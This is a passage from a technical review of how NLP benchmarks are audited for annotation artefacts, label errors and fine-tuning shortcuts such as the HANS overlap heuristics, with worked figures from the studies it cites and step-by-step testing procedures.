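Gururangan's team also divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their baseline got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best full-input model they tried scored 87.6 percent on the easy MNLI items and 64.1 percent on the hard ones. But the hard items still contain artefacts. The baseline often gets them wrong because a cue points to the wrong label, so the model would probably score higher than 64.1 percent with no cues at all.

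Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem either. If you remove every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining examples with that word are neutral or entailed, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing cues across labels, as the mirrored argument dataset does.

### When a partial-input baseline finds nothing

A partial-input baseline at chance does not prove that a dataset is clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by putting one of three code words in the premise and one of three others in the hypothesis. Each of the nine combinations stands for a label, and each code word appears in one combination for each label. Neither sentence alone reveals the label, but a model that sees both can work it out from the combination without understanding either sentence.

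Real data can contain milder versions of this problem. On SNLI, Feng's team trained a BERT classifier that scored 70.1 percent from the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6 percent, so with one apparently useless word the classifier solved 15 percent of the items that the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one such item, the hypothesis is that a boy is crying and the added noun is "camera". Children near cameras in the training data tend to smile, and the classifier correctly chose contradiction.

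### Winograd schemas before and after training

A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which a pronoun refers to a different thing in each. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The original Winograd Schema Challenge has 273 items, written by experts. WinoGrande crowdsourced a much larger collection and used an algorithm to filter out items that simple classifiers could predict.

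Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on WinoGrande and tested it on full and mutilated sentences. In one version, they deleted both candidates from the text, which leaves "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other, they kept only the part with the pronoun. They also scored the twin sentences together, by pair accuracy:

| Test and input | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
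|---|---|---|
| Winograd, full sentence | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| Winograd, candidates deleted | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Winograd, part with the pronoun | 64.9 | 33.9 |
| WinoGrande, full sentence | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| WinoGrande, candidates deleted | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| WinoGrande, part with the pronoun | 53.1 | 22.3 |

The expert-written puzzles evidently contain artefacts, such as an association between "unnecessary" and "crutches" in a sentence about broken ankles. This method finds fewer in WinoGrande. When the candidates were deleted from WinoGrande's sentences, RoBERTa got 31 percent of the pairs right and, by the arithmetic used for the comparative correlative, 25 percent wrong, a gap that could be due to chance. But the method is weaker than a proper partial-input baseline, because RoBERTa had trained on whole sentences and could not have learned cues specific to the fragments.

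WinoGrande items without a twin also seem easier. RoBERTa scored 78.3 percent on the full development set but 71.5 percent on the items with a twin.

To see what encoders can do before training on such puzzles, Elazar and colleagues turned them into gaps: "because the trophy is too ___", with "large" and "small" as the candidates. On WinoGrande, every encoder had a pair accuracy below 25 percent, the score of a guesser, and the team concluded that the models perform randomly. Their figures also give the share of pairs with both items wrong, and that changes the picture:

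| Encoder, before training | Winograd, both right | Winograd, both wrong | WinoGrande, both right | WinoGrande, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 23.9 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 47.8 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 57.6 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 3.5 |

The encoders usually choose the same word for both twins, which keeps pair accuracy low. When their choice changes, it nearly always changes in the right direction. ALBERT's WinoGrande percentages fit 30 right pairs and 5 wrong ones, and guessing would produce a result this lopsided about once in 90,000 attempts. These encoders are therefore not answering at random, though they may use only simple associations between nouns and adjectives. This fits with ALBERT's 77 percent on WinoGrande in Abramson and Emami's test without fine-tuning.

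Training on the gap version raised RoBERTa-large's pair accuracy on items of this kind to 65.0 percent. Elazar and colleagues take such gains as evidence that models learn much of their common sense during fine-tuning, but they acknowledge that ALBERT may already have had some of the knowledge and that training may have taught it how to use that knowledge. Their learning curves are consistent with this second explanation. ALBERT improved abruptly with the first 500 examples and then only slowly, and 500 puzzles cannot teach many facts about trophies, steel or crutches.

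### Artefacts in current benchmarks

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, shows how hard artefacts are to remove. Its makers released a two-choice version in 2025, after other researchers had found that models could exploit the original format. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) described each answer by six surface features, including its length and the number of negations. A logistic regression using only these features, without the question, picked out correct answers with 68.9 percent accuracy. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5 percent.

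They ran the same audit on 13 other benchmarks and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the features do no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.64 for MNLI, 0.59 for SNLI and 0.97 for HaluEval QA, which tests whether models recognise invented answers. HaluEval QA's AUC was so high because its invented answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones average 2.3.

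Namjoo's team then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that contributed most to the pattern. On the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, the six features had an AUC of 0.53, so they no longer helped much, but a stronger baseline might still find a pattern. The team cites Chandak and colleagues, who trained a language model on the answers alone and reached 83 percent on the unpruned version.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may be using knowledge rather than an artefact. For example, a false answer about a common misconception may be recognisable as false on its own. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question whose choices are a soda can, motor oil, medicine and styrofoam plates. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow trick, or it could infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that.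 The software therefore asks models to reconstruct the missing question, and counts a shortcut only if they answer correctly but reconstruct the wrong one. Niven and Kao's warrants raise the same difficulty, since anyone who uses the internet knows that other search engines do not all redirect to Google.

### An artefact that hid what encoders know

Artefacts usually make a model look better than it is, but they can also hide a real difference between two models. In edge probing, a tester freezes an encoder and trains a small classifier to label words or phrases from their vectors, for example as names of people or organisations. Critics had noticed that this often works almost as well with a random, untrained encoder. This seemed to show that the tests measure what the classifier learns rather than what the encoder represents.

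Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 such datasets and found that many test phrases also occur in the training data. If "Google" is always labelled "organisation" there, the classifier can memorise the answer and needs no information about context. Memorising could solve 98 percent of the test items in one part-of-speech dataset, but only 3 percent in a dataset about relations between nouns.

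The two researchers then removed the items that a classifier could solve by memorising. On a task that divides sentences into phrases, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell by 12 percent with pretrained BERT and by 25 percent with a random BERT. Accuracy fell more with random encoders than with pretrained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets. Repeated phrases had made random encoders look nearly as good as trained ones, so the original tests had understated what pretraining contributes.

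### Wrong labels

Wrong labels lower the score that a perfect model can reach. If a share *ε* of the labels in a two-choice test is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy *a* has an expected score of

*a*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *a*)*ε*.

If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95 percent, and a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent scores 68 percent. Pair accuracy falls further, because one wrong label is enough to make a correctly answered pair count as wrong. If the label errors are independent, a perfect model is marked correct on 0.95², or about 90 percent, of the pairs.

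Estimates of the error rate vary widely. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found an average of at least 3.3 percent across ten test sets. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found between 6 and 21 percent in the datasets it examined. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked 200 Winograd items and found five badly written questions but no wrong labels. In reading tests, it found problems with up to about 30 percent of items.

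Random errors on this scale are too few to lower a good model's accuracy to fifty percent, which would require half the labels to be wrong. A systematic error could do it, for example if a program generates the comparative correlative pairs and labels the original items correctly but reverses the labels on the partner items. A perfect model would then be marked right on every original and wrong on every partner, so its accuracy would be exactly fifty percent and its pair accuracy zero. A model that always picks the same word would get the same two scores. Reading ten items by hand is enough to tell these cases apart.

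For larger tests, models can help find suspicious labels. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, checked a test of 4,917 items in which a model chooses the dictionary sense of a word. They sent 363 items to three lexicographers, mainly because most of eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with the label. The lexicographers worked independently and were not told the existing label. When at least two chose the same sense, that sense became the label, which changed 211 labels. The team removed 56 other items because the lexicographers could not answer or all disagreed. On the corrected test, the best models score about 95 percent.

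Because models picked the items, these numbers do not give an error rate for the whole test. Every change also moves a label towards an answer that some model preferred. This method misses any error that the models share with the label. Vendrow and colleagues used a similar method and describe their counts as lower bounds for this reason.

### How to audit a benchmark and a balanced test

The benchmark and the balanced test both need checking, since an artefact can inflate the first score and a labelling error can lower the second. A tester should:

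1. Compute the score for always giving the most frequent label. This, rather than fifty percent or a third, is the score that a partial-input baseline has to beat.
2. Train a new model on each part of the input, and on each combination that should not be enough to solve the task. Test it on items reduced in the same way. Use a strong encoder and at least ten seeds, because a failed run looks just like a clean dataset.
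3. If a baseline succeeds, rank words, answer lengths and answer positions by productivity and coverage to find the cue. Then read some of the solved items to see whether general knowledge could also explain the success.
4. If the balanced test has no training data, divide it into five parts, train the baseline on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this for each part. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends such an audit before a test's release.
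5. Keep matched items in the same part. Otherwise the baseline may memorise an answer from one item and get its partner wrong, and a score below chance can hide an artefact.
6. Ask at least two people to answer the items that strong models get wrong, plus a random sample of the rest, without seeing the labels. The random sample gives an estimate of the error rate.
7. Correct or remove the faulty items, check the balance again, and score every model anew.

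Checking the balance a second time matters because repairs can introduce new faults. Balepur and colleagues found this in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular exam benchmark. Its makers used a language model to write additional wrong answers. This lowered scores as intended, but some of the answers intended as wrong were implausible and others were correct.

### From the benchmark to the classifier

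An artefact in the training data does not prove that a classifier relies on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on 600 items, half from SNLI and half from a related task. They chose items that a partial-input baseline or a simple word-counting model had got right, and then edited the context so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, and the edited one put her in the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment. Any cue in the hypothesis remained, but it still pointed to the original label, which was now wrong.

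RoBERTa-base, trained on the unedited data, artefacts included, scored about 75 percent on the related task. On SNLI, it scored between 76 and 90 percent for five of the six kinds of label change, so it was mostly using the premise. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it scored 42 percent on 50 items. A word-counting classifier that also saw the full input scored only 16 percent on the SNLI items. A classifier can therefore use the context properly for most kinds of change and still fail on one, and only items on which a suspected rule gives the wrong answer will show where it fails.

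## Checking for shortcuts learned in fine-tuning

A label artefact is a property of a dataset, whereas a shortcut is a rule that a particular trained model follows. A good benchmark score does not rule out a shortcut. A model that follows one can reach a low training loss and score as well as any other classifier if the benchmark has almost no items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Suppose a classifier fine-tuned on MNLI answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Given the pair of items about Anna and Ben, with "Anna is louder than Ben" as the hypothesis, it answers "entailment" twice and is right once, because both versions of the premise contain all five words. Over many such pairs, its accuracy is fifty percent and its pair accuracy is zero, whatever the encoder has learned about comparative correlatives.

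### Three overlap rules

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect rules of this kind. It targets three of them:

| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis… | Premise and hypothesis for which the rule is wrong | MNLI training examples that fit | MNLI training examples that contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
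| contains only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The rules are nested, so the counts for lexical overlap include those for the other two. Where the overlap rule applies, it is right 89 percent of the time.

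Only 261 of the 392,702 training examples contradict the overlap rule, so a classifier that got all of them wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. At the same rate, the 9,815 items of the MNLI development set would include six or seven such cases, too few to affect the score noticeably. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can learn to answer "contradiction" in those cases and keep the overlap rule for the rest.

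The strict form of the overlap rule applies to only 0.6 percent of the training examples. Classifiers therefore probably learn a looser rule, such as that "entailment" is more likely when the two sentences share more words.

HANS consists of 30,000 items from 30 templates. The rule gives the right answer for half the items and the wrong answer for the rest. HANS uses nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, because a model could otherwise reject a sentence like "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. HANS has only two labels, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "not entailed".

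### Accuracy by label

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Averaging their results over the templates gives these figures for BERT-base and for ESIM, an older recurrent network without pretraining on this scale:

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.3 | 98.9 | 1.3 | 50.1 |
| BERT-base | 84.1 | 98.0 | 12.1 | 55.1 |

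ESIM answers "entailment" to nearly 99 percent of the items, which is right for one half of the test and wrong for the other, so it seems to be guessing if you look only at the last column. Its MNLI score rules out a failed run.

People find HANS harder than MNLI, but they do not make the same kind of mistake as fine-tuned models. Crowdworkers averaged 76 percent on HANS, with similar accuracy on the entailed items (75 percent) and the others (77 percent). This average excludes 105 of the 200 participants, who failed at least one of ten simple control questions. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97 percent.

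BERT's few successes are uneven. Given sentences such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly judged in 49 percent of cases that "The doctor resigned" doesn't follow. It never recognised that "The lawyer danced" doesn't follow either. This pattern fits a general preference for answering "entailment" when words overlap, with exceptions for some constructions.

### A hundred runs of the same encoder

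All of these BERT figures come from a single fine-tuning run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. Each run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes over the same examples. Only the starting weights of the classifier head and the order of the examples changed between runs.

On MNLI, the runs were nearly interchangeable. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two gave the same label to 93 percent of the items on average. On HANS they all scored at least 93 percent where the overlap rules give the right answer. Where the lexical overlap rule gives the wrong answer, they ranged from 5 to 55 percent:

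| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
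| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A single fine-tuning run doesn't show whether BERT in general can tell "The senators mentioned the artist" from its reverse. Someone who got the worst run would report that it cannot, while someone who got the best run would report that it mostly can.

An overall HANS score hides most of this variation. The items in the table make up a sixth of the test, so the gap between 5 and 55 percent on them changes the overall score by only about eight points. The mean over all runs and items is about 57 percent, which again combines 98 percent on the entailed items with 15 percent on the others.

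McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can end at many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well. A later finding by Juneja and colleagues supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that runs that did well on these items and runs that did poorly lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Both basins have low loss, unlike the region where a run ends up when training itself fails, so training does not push a run out of the shortcut basin.

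### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the general problem. Training looks for a model *f* with a low expected loss on data from the training distribution *P*:

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], with (*X*, *Y*) drawn from *P*

Here *X* is an input, *Y* its correct label and ℓ the loss. The procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally low values of *R*. Similarly, the equation *x* + *y* = 10 has many solutions, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 5, so picking one requires an arbitrary choice. In fine-tuning, the random seed determines which model is returned.

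They distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which a model cannot reach the best benchmark score without using a misleading feature. Their example is a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The marks reflect the doctors' judgement, which may draw on information missing from the image, so ignoring them would lower the score on the training distribution. A structural conflict should produce the same defect in every run, whereas defects from underspecification vary between runs.

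The HANS results mostly fit underspecification. A classifier that handled subjects and objects correctly would score just as well on MNLI, and some runs came much closer to handling them correctly than others. But the passives in the last row of the table show that variation across seeds is not a complete test for underspecification. No run got more than 4 percent of them right, although answering them correctly is also compatible with a good MNLI score. Similar results across seeds can also mean that training from these pretrained weights nearly always arrives at the same shortcut.

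McCoy, Min and Linzen kept the pretrained weights fixed and expected larger differences if these varied too. For their language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned each of five pretrained checkpoints 20 times, which lets them compare the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. They found signs of underspecification in every field they examined, including medical imaging and health record analysis.

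### Phrases that share their words

If a shortcut persists because the training data seldom contradicts it, training on data that consistently contradicts it should help. Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, tested this with two-word phrases on the base sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and three related models. They examined whether a model's vector for a phrase reflects what the words mean together or only which words occur.

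In one test, a small classifier received the vectors of a pair of two-word phrases and decided whether the phrases were paraphrases. It scored over 90 percent when the non-paraphrase pairs were random, because random phrases rarely share a word. Yu and Ettinger then kept only pairs that shared exactly one word, so "heavy rain" might be paired with "heavy downpour" or "heavy traffic". Accuracy fell to just above chance.

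The other test used 410 pairs of phrases containing the same two words in opposite order, such as "law school" and "school law". People had rated how similar the two meanings were, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the similarity of the model's vectors. A model that ignores how the words combine should get a correlation near zero, rather than a score of fifty percent. BERT's best correlation was about 0.2.

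The researchers then fine-tuned each model on each of two datasets. The first was part of PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that use nearly the same words but may or may not have the same meaning. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are not paraphrases, but swapping "study" and "job" in "What should I prefer, study or job?" doesn't change its meaning. The second dataset contained 215,154 phrases of different lengths, each with one of five sentiment labels.

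Fine-tuning on PAWS or on the sentiment data did little for the phrase vectors. On pairs that shared one word, RoBERTa's best accuracy rose by about two points after PAWS and three after the sentiment data, and every model stayed close to chance. On pairs with the same two words, training on PAWS lowered the correlation at many layers of most models. Sentiment training raised BERT's best correlation from about 0.2 to 0.39, mainly because of a peak at the fourth layer in the first token's vector, but it lowered RoBERTa's correlations.

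The models did learn PAWS itself, with test scores between 80 and 91 percent, and Yu and Ettinger looked for a shortcut that could explain this. They measured how far the first swapped word moves, as a share of the sentence length:

relative swapping distance = (change in the word's position) / (length of the longer sentence)

"Study" moves two places in a seven-word sentence, which gives a distance of 0.29. "Bad" moves three places in a six-word sentence, which gives 0.5. In PAWS, pairs with a short distance tend to be paraphrases and pairs with a long one tend not to be. The fine-tuned models' answers followed the same tendency. A classifier that saw only this distance scored 71.3 percent.

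This last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, report accuracy on the same part of PAWS both overall and separately for paraphrases and other pairs, and their figures imply that only about 28 percent of the pairs are paraphrases. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would therefore score about 72 percent. Distance may be linked to the label, but the single-number classifier's score does not show that this link is enough to solve any part of the task. The best models score about 20 points above this baseline, so they must have learned something more, even if it did not carry over to two-word phrases.

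### Larger models and longer training

Bandel and colleagues found much less reliance on overlap in larger models and after longer training. They fine-tuned each model six times, with different seeds and learning rates, and tested it after one pass over the data and after six. The table shows their median results on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The last column averages the two columns before it and is approximate because their medians may come from different runs.

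| Model | Passes | MNLI | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
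| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

RoBERTa-base improves by 33 points between the first and the sixth pass, while its MNLI score rises by only 1.2. A tester who stopped training once the benchmark score levelled off would have had a model that still relied on the shortcut.

The team measures reliance on the rule by subtracting accuracy where the rule is wrong from accuracy where it is right. For BERT-base this difference shrinks from 93.7 to 18.5, but the average of the two accuracies hardly changes. After six passes, BERT-base answers "entailment" to 62 percent of the entailed items and 56.5 percent of the others. It has mostly stopped preferring "entailment" but still barely tells the two kinds of item apart. A model that guesses at random would have a difference of zero, the best possible value, so the measure is only useful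 alongside accuracy.

Training settings other than the number of passes must also matter. In the 100-run study, BERT-base averaged 96 and 28 percent on the same two kinds of item after three passes. The mean of those two scores is 62 percent, which is higher than BERT-base reached here after either one pass or six.

The gains were smaller on paraphrases. The team trained models on ordinary question pairs from Quora and tested them on PAWS. On pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, RoBERTa-large got 19 percent right after one pass and 24 percent after six. The best model, the large version of the encoder ELECTRA, reached 42 percent. In a third task, deciding whether a text answers a question, a larger ELECTRA did better than a smaller one on the misleading items (72 percent versus 55 after six passes), but longer training made almost no difference.

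Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models do better on HANS because they are better at learning from rare examples, such as the few in MNLI that contradict the overlap rule. They measured the perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss per token) of pretrained models on 3,000 new sentences. RoBERTa-large was only slightly better than RoBERTa-base on common kinds of sentence (2.2 versus 2.4), but much better on improbable ones (9.4 versus 14.1). This fits the explanation but does not test it, because the larger model also differs in other ways that could help it on HANS.

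#### How both findings can hold

Yu and Ettinger tested only base-size models, but model size cannot be the main reason for the different results, since RoBERTa-base did well on HANS after six passes. A more important difference is what each team measured. On HANS, the encoder takes in the premise and hypothesis together and can compare their words directly. To reject "The artist mentioned the senators", it has to detect that two nouns have changed roles. In the phrase tests, the encoder processes each phrase separately, so its vectors alone have to reflect the whole meaning, including how a law school differs from school law.

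The training data also differed. MNLI covers many kinds of inference, and its few counterexamples are evidently enough for a RoBERTa model to learn about word order in sentences. None of MNLI, PAWS or the sentiment data directly trains a model to place phrases with similar meanings close together. A fine-tuned encoder can therefore stop relying on word overlap in one task while its phrase vectors still mostly reflect which words occur. The PAWS results support this, because the large models that nearly solved the overlap part of HANS after training on MNLI still did poorly on PAWS after training on Quora questions.

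### Related words in newer models

Recent studies have found a strong pull of shared or related words in much newer models. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested decoders from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, with up to 14 billion parameters. Each item consists of two sentences that differ in one word. One describes a possible event and the other an impossible one, and a model is right if it gives the possible sentence a higher probability. The table shows the range of scores for different endings of "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ___" and similar sentences:

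| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical) | stamp (unrelated) | 96–100% |
| doctor (typical) | medication (related) | 86–98% |
| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87–99% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 69–79% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68–85% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 17–43% |

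On a test with only the first kind of item, these models would seem to tell possible events from impossible ones almost perfectly. In the last row, where relatedness favours the impossible sentence, every model scores below 50 percent. With 154 pairs, the best of these scores is not clearly below chance, but most of the others are. On a smaller Mandarin test, the scores for the same comparison ranged from 22 to 50 percent.

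Larger models did not do better. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters had the lowest English score, at 17 percent, and the Pythia models did not rise above chance on this comparison at any size or stage of training. Common words also had an advantage over rare ones, which the researchers name as a possible confound, but they still found an effect of relatedness after controlling for word frequency.

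Nobody had fine-tuned these models, so this preference comes from pretraining rather than from a shortcut learned in fine-tuning. It makes sense there, because a text about a cure is far more likely to mention medication than a guest. Giving an event a high probability is also different from judging it possible, and the same models might answer correctly if asked directly. Encoders seem to have a similar weakness. Michaelov and colleagues cite work by Jones and colleagues (2022) in which BERT and RoBERTa did not consistently prefer unusual events to impossible ones, even when word relatedness was balanced.

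Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked at vectors instead of probabilities. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models that had been trained specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together. Each item has three sentences, for example:

- **Anchor:** A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake.
- **Paraphrase:** The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon.
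- **Distractor:** A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake.

With *d* for the distance between two sentence vectors, a model succeeds if

*d*(anchor, paraphrase) < min{*d*(anchor, distractor), *d*(paraphrase, distractor)}

The right pair has to be the closest of three, so random distances would succeed a third of the time.

The specialised embedding models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or place. They did poorly when it changed an attribute, such as describing a closed pizza box instead of an open one, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. In all the models, errors caused by shared words became less common in the later layers but did not disappear. Additional training to follow instructions helped mostly in those layers.

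Such errors matter when software compares texts by their vectors. Rizwan's team tested BERTScore, a widely used measure of summary quality that works this way, on real summaries and on generated texts that had a high word overlap but did not summarise the document. On 64 percent of the documents, the generated text scored at least as high as the real summary. With BARTScore, which uses a model's word probabilities instead, this happened on 20 percent.

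This doesn't prove that the vectors lack the relevant information. A distance combines the differences across all parts of two vectors, so larger differences that record which words occur can mask a small one that records who holds the spoon. A classifier trained on the same vectors might still detect the small difference.

### How to test for a shortcut

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test: comparing accuracy across groups of items, testing on a changed distribution, and making controlled edits to single items. For a fine-tuned encoder, a tester can combine them as follows:

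1. **Write down the suspected rule.** It must be precise enough to predict an answer for every item, for example "entailment if the premise contains every word of the hypothesis".
2. **Build four groups of items.** Combine high and low word overlap with both labels. HANS has only high overlap, so it cannot distinguish an overlap rule from a general preference for "entailment". A classifier with an overlap rule will favour "entailment" only in the high-overlap groups.
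3. **Report accuracy for each label in each group.** Adding the two accuracies and subtracting 100 gives the difference between how often the classifier answers "entailment" when it is right and when it is wrong. ESIM's result on HANS is 98.9 + 1.3 − 100 = 0.2 points, so it hardly distinguishes the labels at all. RoBERTa-large reached 92 points on the overlap items after six passes.
4. **Use matched edits.** Change as little as possible, so that the correct label changes but the suspected cue does not. Swapping "doctor" and "lawyer" in the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" does this for the hypothesis "The doctor visited the lawyer". Then make an edit that removes the cue and leaves the label alone, such as replacing "visited" in the hypothesis with "went to see". Score the first kind of edit by pair accuracy and the second by decision flips.
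5. **Repeat the fine-tuning with many seeds.** Report the whole range, and don't choose a run by its benchmark score.
6. **Test at several points in training.** Save the model after one, three and six passes, for example, even if the benchmark score has stopped rising.

For the comparative correlative, step 4 could replace the hypothesis "Anna is louder than Ben" with "Anna makes more noise than Ben". The premise no longer contains all the hypothesis's words, so a strict overlap rule does not apply. If the classifier now gives different and correct answers for the two versions of the premise, it can tell them apart, and the shortcut caused its earlier errors. If it still gives the same answer for both, it may be following another shortcut, or the encoder may not represent the construction's rules.

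The 100 runs show how many seeds a comparison needs. On the items that contradict the overlap rule, accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points. If two equally good training methods are compared with one run each, their accuracies will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 17 points. With 20 runs each, the standard deviation of the difference in mean accuracy falls to about 4 points.

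Even if a shortcut appears with every seed and survives longer training, it is weak evidence of what the encoder contains. In the original HANS experiment, BERT-base scored zero on reversed subjects and objects. But McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen cite work by Goldberg in which the same pretrained model did well at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They doubt that fine-tuning on MNLI removed this ability, but checking that requires comparing the encoder's vectors before and after fine-tuning.

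## Comparing what the encoder holds before and after fine-tuning

After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT-base usually accepts that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor". Its pretrained vectors seem to contain the information needed to reject this inference. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which a small classifier recovered semantic roles, such as who pays whom, from BERT's vectors with over 90 percent accuracy. Either fine-tuning damaged this information or the fine-tuned classifier does not use it. To find out which, a tester has to check the vectors for this information before and after fine-tuning.

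### Probing classifiers

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that learns to predict some property of a text from an encoder's frozen vectors. Weissweiler and colleagues used probes to show that encoders recognise the form of the comparative correlative. To find out whether an encoder also represents its meaning, a tester could:

1. Take the paired items about Anna and Ben, replace the gap sentence with "Anna is bigger than Ben. Anna is louder than Ben", and label the last statement true for A and false for B.
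2. Divide the items by adjective. The probe trains on 15 antonym pairs, and the test uses 5 others.
3. Run every text through the frozen encoder and save two vectors from each layer: that of the opening token and the average over all tokens.
4. Train a logistic regression for each layer and each kind of vector. With *x* for the vector, it computes *p*(true) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes only *w* and *b*.
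5. Compute pair accuracy on the new adjectives.
6. Repeat the procedure with a fine-tuned copy of the encoder and with a copy whose weights are random.

Probing every layer is worthwhile because the top one is often not the best. In *How Much Do Pretrained Language Models Know About Word Senses?*, Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli represented each sense of a word by the average vector of its examples and measured how close new occurrences came to these averages, without any fine-tuning. DeBERTa-v3 separated the senses best, and its seventh and eighth layers were about 15 points more accurate than its output layer. A similar gap could be one reason why the corrected 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa scored 50.5 percent on the word-sense task WiC without fine-tuning, since a prediction head works from the top of the encoder. But DeBERTa-v3 is a different model, and the prompt may have caused the low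 score.

In the decoders that Rizwan and colleagues tested, vectors from layers about 40 to 60 percent of the way up did worse on several tests of meaning than vectors from later layers, so the middle layers are not always the right place to look either.

### Random labels as a control

A probe can score well by memorising which label goes with which word, even if the encoder represents nothing about the property being tested. Edge probes can do this with names like "Google".

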